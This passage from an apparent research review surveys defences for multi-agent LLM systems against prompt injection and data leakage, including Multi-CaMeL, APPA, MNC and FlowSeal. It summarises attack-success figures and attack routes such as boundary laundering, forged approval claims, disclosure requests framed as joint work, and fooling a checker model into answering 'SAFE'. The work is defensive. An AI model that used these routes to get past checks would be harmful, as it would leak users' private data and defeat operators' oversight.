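Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of named variables. The receiving agent's planner can read the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The variables hold all data from tools and keep their tags, and the planner cannot read their contents. In the example, the messaging agent's planner would see only that it must send a variable to the colleague.

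To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration, and the table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | Each agent runs CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
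| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL in each agent stopped nearly all the attacks, and those that still succeeded all used boundary laundering. The benchmark's fixed attacks were not designed to exploit that weakness, so 0.2% probably understates how often a determined attacker could succeed. Multi-CaMeL removes this route by design, and the proof is stronger evidence of that than the small difference in the table.

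Multi-CaMeL's extra protection reduced task success only slightly on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 points with CaMeL and a further 0.85 with Multi-CaMeL.

Multi-CaMeL does not prevent branch steering, since untrusted data can still determine which planned request one agent sends to another. Like CaMeL's, its interpreter could also miss an instruction's dependence on untrusted data through a branch not taken, so the current software does not fully enforce the rule its guarantee depends on. Multi-CaMeL does avoid the leak through CaMeL's retry loop, because it does not retry failed plans.

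### A reviewer that has to read the summary

Hiding data in variables works when an agent only has to pass the data on, but an agent that must assess the data has to read it. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests such a case with a chain of four agents. A supervisor assigns a task, and a researcher with few permissions retrieves documents and summarises them. A validator reads the summary and approves or rejects the task. If it approves, an executor with permission to change a database carries the task out.

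In one attack, a retrieved document falsely claimed that someone had already approved the task. The claim reached the validator through the researcher's summary. The model, Gemma 4 31B, handled 60 tasks in each of three rounds, and 24 of the tasks were unsafe. Even with no other defence, the false approval never led to an unsafe action.

The attack still did damage, because it led the validator to reject 59.3% of the legitimate tasks as suspicious. With an authorization check in front of the executor, the validator rejected 49.1%. The check can only block tasks the validator has already approved, so it cannot have caused this drop, which probably reflects variation in the model's answers. An attacker who wanted to disrupt the company's work would have succeeded with or without the check.

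The researchers also tested a validator that the attacker fully controlled. They replaced it with code that forged an approval for every task, so without further checks all the unsafe actions went ahead. Signed approvals did not help when the attacker had the signing key. An independent policy check on the executor's action stopped every unsafe action, even though the validator remained compromised. The result supports placing a final check outside the models, although the same researchers wrote both the tasks and the policies.

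Finally, they added a model that removed claims of prior approval from the summary before the validator read it. The validator's rejections of legitimate tasks fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, but the share of unsafe tasks it approved rose from zero to 4.2%. The forged claims had apparently made it more cautious about everything. The policy check still blocked the unsafe actions.

### Decisions that depend only on relevant content

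The validator made bad decisions even though no hostile instruction changed the order of the agents' work and no private data leaked. Qu and colleagues include this kind of failure in a broader standard, which they call intent-to-execution integrity. An agent meets it if four properties hold together:

- Instruction integrity: every action follows from an authenticated user's instruction, or from content to which the user has delegated trust.
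- Data-flow integrity: sensitive data reaches only authorised destinations.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant content does not affect the agent's decisions.
- Tool integrity: each tool does only what its description says.

Planner-and-reader designs generally assume tool integrity, which is risky where anyone can publish a tool. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 add-on skills for agents that found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of them.

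Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL with full, provable enforcement of instruction and data-flow integrity, and with no enforcement of the other two. The data-flow rating is too generous, because Garby and colleagues found leaks and CaMeL lacks a proof. Its lack of protection for judgment is harder to dispute. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. A paper may receive a better review if its text says it is the best work in its field, even though the agent makes no forbidden tool call and leaks nothing.

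They define judgment integrity by the condition

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where J is the agent's decision, q is the user's request, d is the document and δ is irrelevant material that someone has added to it. The condition must hold for every such δ. Material is irrelevant if it does not change the answer that a correct reasoner would give.

Separation cannot enforce this condition by hiding the document, because the document is the evidence for the decision. Labels do not help either, because they would mark every review as dependent on an untrusted paper, including the honest ones.

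A tester can look for violations by adding irrelevant text to a document and checking whether the decision changes. Safin and colleagues' experiment is close to this test. The validator rejected far more legitimate tasks when it could read a forged approval, which has no bearing on whether a task is legitimate.

But the tester has to know the correct decision to know which material is irrelevant. That is possible for a sum or a refund rule, but reviewers of a scientific paper often disagree about its merits. It can also be unclear whether a detail is irrelevant, since praise from experts might be useful evidence if it is genuine. Models also give varying answers, so the tester has to compare many runs with and without the added text.

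The operator of the overnight email assistant could run such a test on old emails that staff had already handled correctly. The test would measure the failure rate only for the additions the operator tried, and an attacker would look for others. Qu and colleagues found no existing technique that can guarantee judgment integrity against all such additions.

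## What it costs to bring separated data back together

The overnight email assistant has to combine a stranger's message with a customer's account record to write a useful reply. Designers who track data with labels agree that the reply takes on the restrictions of both sources, but they disagree about what should happen next. The system can keep the strict label, which is safe but may stop the assistant from sending anything, or someone can decide that part of the result may be sent. Security researchers call this deliberate, rule-governed relaxation of a label "declassification".

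### How one read restricts later steps

Write a label as ℓ = (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is its level of trust, with untrusted ranking below trusted. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result carries the join of their labels, which keeps the restrictions of both:

ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

An agent that keeps everything in one context applies this rule after every read. Suppose a support agent starts with a context that anyone may read and counts as trusted.

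| Step | Context label afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a customer's billing record (staff only, trusted) | Staff, trusted | Allowed |
| 2. Post a routine notice on a public status page | Staff, trusted | Blocked, because the public may not read the context |
| 3. Email a supplier about a delivery | Staff, trusted | Blocked, because the supplier is not staff |
| 4. Read a public forum thread (anyone, untrusted) | Staff, untrusted | Allowed |
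| 5. Change a setting in an internal database | Staff, untrusted | Blocked, because the change requires trusted data |

The software blocks the notice and the email even though they may contain nothing from the billing record. This problem is called label creep. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that further reads can never lift such a block, because combining labels intersects their sets of permitted readers and takes the lowest trust level, which cannot add a reader or raise trust.

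The agent could have posted the notice before it opened the record. That order is not always possible, because the sales agent in OpenAI's example needs the customer's record to know whom to search for. Labels can also spread without data moving, as in CaMeL's strict mode. *SPA* (2026), another design with a planner and a reader, also gives each step the label of the condition that led to it, so a notice that the agent posts only when the account is overdue becomes as restricted as the record.

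### Rearranging the agents

A company can slow this spread by dividing the work among several agents, each with its own context. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much this helps. They generated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, in which some calls depended on the results of others. In most experiments, they divided the calls among five agents. Some calls brought in sensitive data, and any agent that received or forwarded such data kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task.

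They measured the loss of usefulness as

L(τ, G) = (sensitive tool calls) / (all tool calls)

L_excess(τ, G) = L(τ, G) − L(τ, G_min)

Here τ is the task and G is the layout of links between agents. A call counts as sensitive if it brings in sensitive data or runs on an agent already labeled sensitive. G_min is an ideal layout that directly links two agents if and only if their calls depend on each other.

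When four of a task's 20 calls were sensitive, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points in a star, where every message goes through a central agent, about 4 in a hierarchy, and about 3 in a ring. A full mesh, which links every pair of agents, did as well as the ideal layout. Across nine layouts, the loss fell as the share of possible direct links rose (rank correlation −0.96). Direct links help because messages don't pass through intermediate agents, which would pick up the label.

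The layout matters less than this correlation suggests. In a task of 20 calls, five percentage points is one call, while the four calls that bring in sensitive data make up 20% under any layout. Each direct link also needs monitoring, and a full mesh has 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents, such as one that handles all banking data, also reduced the loss.

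Gregory and colleagues did not run a language model in their simulation, so it cannot show how many tasks a real system would fail. Their measure counts calls that carry the sensitive label, whether or not a policy would block them. A real agent might leave the sensitive reads until last, find another route after a refusal, or give up. The simulated coordinator also takes on the label of everything it forwards, whereas FIDES can pass a value in a variable that its planner never reads. They leave tests on real workloads to future work, but conclude that layout alone cannot remove the need for declassification.

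### Labels that follow only copied text

Another way to limit label creep is to label an output only if it actually drew on a restricted source. The simplest version would track copied text. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) gives evidence that such labels would miss a great deal. The paper uses 400 test scenarios written for 20 real agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, data from a marked source influences a later sensitive action.

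Private data and external content can influence what an agent does in several ways. An agent may put the meaning of a confidential note into a memo without copying its wording. A web page may change which tool the agent calls, even though none of the page's text appears in the call. An agent may also store a confidential forecast in one session and use it in a report days later. A system that tracks labels only within a session will have lost the forecast's label by then.

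NeuroTaint, an auditing tool, first looks for copied text and then for similar meaning. If it finds neither, it uses a model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral. It also saves labels with stored memories.

Copied text was the main evidence in only 60 of the 200 scenarios with real influence. The other 140 required comparing meanings or running the test with a neutral source. Labels that followed only copied text would probably miss most of the influence in this benchmark, but the researchers chose the mix of cases, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

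NeuroTaint detected 187 of the 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.928. A baseline modelled on FIDES scored 0.522, with 108 detections and 106 false alarms. Because its labels were broad, the baseline treated almost any path from a marked source to a sensitive tool as influence, and it raised false alarms in about half of the harmless scenarios. Its 92 misses are harder to interpret because 40 of them came from four frameworks in which the baseline never flagged anything, which suggests a problem with how it was connected to them.

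NeuroTaint examines logs after the agent has acted, so it can help an operator trace a leak but cannot stop one. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that a system could use when deciding whether to intervene. They slightly change the numerical representation of a passage and calculate how much the model's output probabilities shift. In a hiring example, a hostile instruction in an applicant's CV had an estimated influence of 82 bits on the recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's criteria.

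They also prove that the measure does not understate influence when the changes are very small. Replacing a whole sentence is a much larger change, so the proof does not show that a passage with a low score is harmless. They got their best results when a second language model examined the flagged passages and made the final decision.

### Recovering after a blocked step

If labels have to be broad, a useful agent needs exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two kinds, declassification for private data and endorsement for untrusted data, which the LLMbda calculus also offers. The overnight assistant may need declassification to send order details to a customer, and endorsement to act on an order number that arrived in an email.

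Before each tool call runs, Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, works out what the context label would be afterwards and checks the call against that label. Suppose a tool reads a confidential file and emails it in one call. The label before the call would allow the email, and a check after the call would come too late. APPA treats data from an unlabelled tool as unknown, and a sensitive step that depends on that data fails unless an approved program can determine the label. This default is safer than the one in Microsoft's Agent Framework.

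When APPA blocks a call, it lists the ways forward that the operator's policy allows:

- The agent completes a missing step, such as logging a clearance before it sends contract terms.
- An authority approves this exact call once. The approval does not change the context label or carry over to later calls.
- An approved program transforms the data, for instance by removing personal details.
- A temporary copy of the agent reads the restricted data and returns only a value in a fixed form, such as a yes or no. The main agent never sees the rest.

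In the support example, the temporary copy could open the billing record and report whether the account is active. The main agent could still post its public notice if the operator had declared that the answer may be public. Like the yes-or-no answers in FIDES, this answer can still be false or reveal something about the record.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office tasks, with three current models. The last two rows of the table come from a separate test in which they removed one recovery method at a time.

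| Version | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive policy, three models | 91.0% | 32.8% |
| Full APPA, three models | 89.2% | 0% |
| Full APPA, GPT-5.6 Luna only | 88.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no temporary copies | 56.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no remedy plans after a block | 35.0% | 0% |

These last two rows measure label creep with a real model, which the simulation did not do. Blocking without remedy plans stopped every attack, but the agent failed nearly two-thirds of its tasks. The size of the effect depends on the tasks, which the researchers designed to require recovery.

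APPA reduced task completion more on AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks that other people wrote. It completed 70.8% of the runs and an unprotected agent completed 90.0%, although the unprotected agent's figure includes runs in which an attack also succeeded. Some of APPA's failures were correct answers that lacked an exact phrase the scoring program required. No attack succeeded against APPA in 720 runs, while 235 succeeded against the unprotected agent. APPA's 1,320 runs without a successful attack across the two benchmarks repeat 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be.

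Two configurations of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks and let through 26% to 35% of the attacks. Their policies did not include the benchmark's rules about recipients and the order of steps, so this result is weak evidence of what a well-configured FIDES could do.

### Releasing only what a task needs

An exception can still release too much. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has access to the reason a user is unavailable and a coordinator that needs only a meeting time. The paper's system, Minimum-Necessary Communication, attaches a contract to each release. The contract specifies the purpose, the recipient, the permitted fields, how long the data remains usable, where the recipient may forward it, and whether anyone may store it in memory.

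The application's developers write a set of possible messages, D, ranging from a full explanation to a bare receipt. MNC then chooses

d* = the d in D with the lowest R(d; H, Z), such that valid(d) = 1 and need(d) = 1

R is the estimated risk that the message reveals something private, given public information Z and, in one version, earlier messages H. The function valid checks the contract, and the function need checks that the message is sufficient for the task. In the scheduling example, MNC would send the chosen time but not the reason.

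Xu and colleagues ran 200 scenarios on each of three small open models. They measured leakage by how much more accurately an attacker could guess a private fact after seeing the agents' internal messages as well as the public result. The table shows this gain in accuracy for the most successful of five attackers.

| What the agents shared | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
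| Everything | 37.3% | 32.6 points |
| Text from a filter that rewrites messages | 32.5% | 6.3 points |
| Messages chosen by MNC | 56.7% | 3.5 points |
| MNC with a limit on total leakage | 47.3% | 2.6 points |
| The same, with a trusted broker for difficult cases | 37.8% | 1.7 points |

Sharing less improved the agents' work, perhaps because small models handle short messages better. Stronger models may not benefit in the same way. Most of the privacy benefit came from brevity, since agents that sent only a fixed kind of receipt leaked as little as MNC. Those agents completed 52.8% of the tasks.

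The contract mattered more after the first delivery. When the released text was identical, the rewriting filter failed to stop 99.9% of forbidden later uses, such as forwarding or permanent storage, while MNC failed to stop 0.4%. A simpler monitor also did well, missing 0.8%. Such rules work only inside the system, so once a search provider has received a query, the sales company's software cannot make the provider delete it.

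Some tasks have no harmless receipt. On 400 tasks designed to include such cases, agents that shared everything completed 86.5% but exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. MNC reduced exposure to 4.2% and completion to 68.4%. With the leakage limit and the broker, the agents completed 80.4% with 1.6% exposure, but sent 41.6% of the cases to the broker. The broker is a trusted program that works directly on the private data, so the operator has to protect it.

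A contract can also let information leak through the choice between permitted values. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, offering Tuesday instead of Thursday revealed why a user was busy on Monday. A contract that permits one meeting time would allow either offer.

### A checker at the boundary

MNC needs developers who can foresee the useful messages. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, instead let the agent write freely and examine the result before it leaves. Their system, FlowSeal, gives private records labels based on who owns them. Ordinary code intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It allows content c to go to destination d only if

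ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE

The first condition is that the destination is cleared for everything in the content's label. If it is not, a separate language model receives the protected records and the proposed message, and answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". This check addresses the gap that Tran-Truong and colleagues identified in Proposition 1, that a monitor that cannot see content cannot protect a permitted destination visible to outsiders. The guarantee explicitly excludes leaks that occur because the model wrongly answers "SAFE".

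Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against outsiders who persuade an assistant to disclose someone's private information. In their new attacks, the outsider presents disclosure as joint work, infers information from what the assistant leaves unchanged, or splits the request and the disclosure between two channels. These attacks obtained 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items when a prompt made the assistant follow a strict consent procedure, and 0.5% to 2.3% when it used FlowSeal. No attack in the study obtained more than 3.3% against FlowSeal. The assistant completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks with FlowSeal, close to the 75.9% it completed with the best alternative.

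The researchers also changed one part of FlowSeal at a time and repeated the attack that presents disclosure as joint work.

| Version | Private items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker replaced by a rule that always blocks | 1.3% | 0% |
| Checker replaced by a rule that always allows | 24.9% | 79.4% |

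The code ensures that a check happens, but almost all of the system's usefulness depends on the checker's answers. The zero is an extreme case, because every recipient in the test was unknown to the system and the data owners ignored requests for permission.

FlowSeal also withheld much of the data it should have shared. When owners were willing to consent, it delivered 32.7% of the requested private items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four alternatives. The agent asked for consent less often, so some of its low leakage may come from a general tendency to share less.

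### Whether the model that decides becomes a new deputy

FlowSeal's checker can authorise a release that the outsider cannot, and it reads a message shaped by the outsider's request. If a misleading message makes it answer "SAFE", the outsider has used the checker's authority, which satisfies Gallo's four conditions for a confused deputy. The checker is a much weaker deputy than the agent because it cannot choose the recipient, write the message or call a tool. But Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection from their study, so they did not test how the checker responds to a message written by a hijacked agent. They report that paraphrase is the checker's main weakness, and a hijacked agent could paraphrase on purpose.

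One way to limit this risk is to let a model refuse a release but never approve one on its own. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a classifier can veto a release or refer it to someone else, but its approval is not enough. Each permission covers one exact message to one recipient and can be used only once. *SafeFlow* (2026) similarly lets a model point to evidence for a release but not authorise it alone. An attacker who fools such a model removes one safeguard but does not gain the power to release data.

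APPA lets rules, people or a model grant exceptions, but the operator sets limits in advance on what each may approve. A model allowed to approve emails only to existing suppliers could still approve sending one of them the wrong file, but it could not approve a message to a stranger. These limits reduce the damage from a bad decision but do not make the decision more reliable. People are not a dependable substitute for the model, since volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved about a quarter of unsafe requests even with the best screen.

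The operator of the overnight assistant could write a rule that sends an order's delivery status only to the email address already on the account. A model could block any reply that seemed to contain more than that. Customers with unusual questions would have to wait until staff arrived in the morning.
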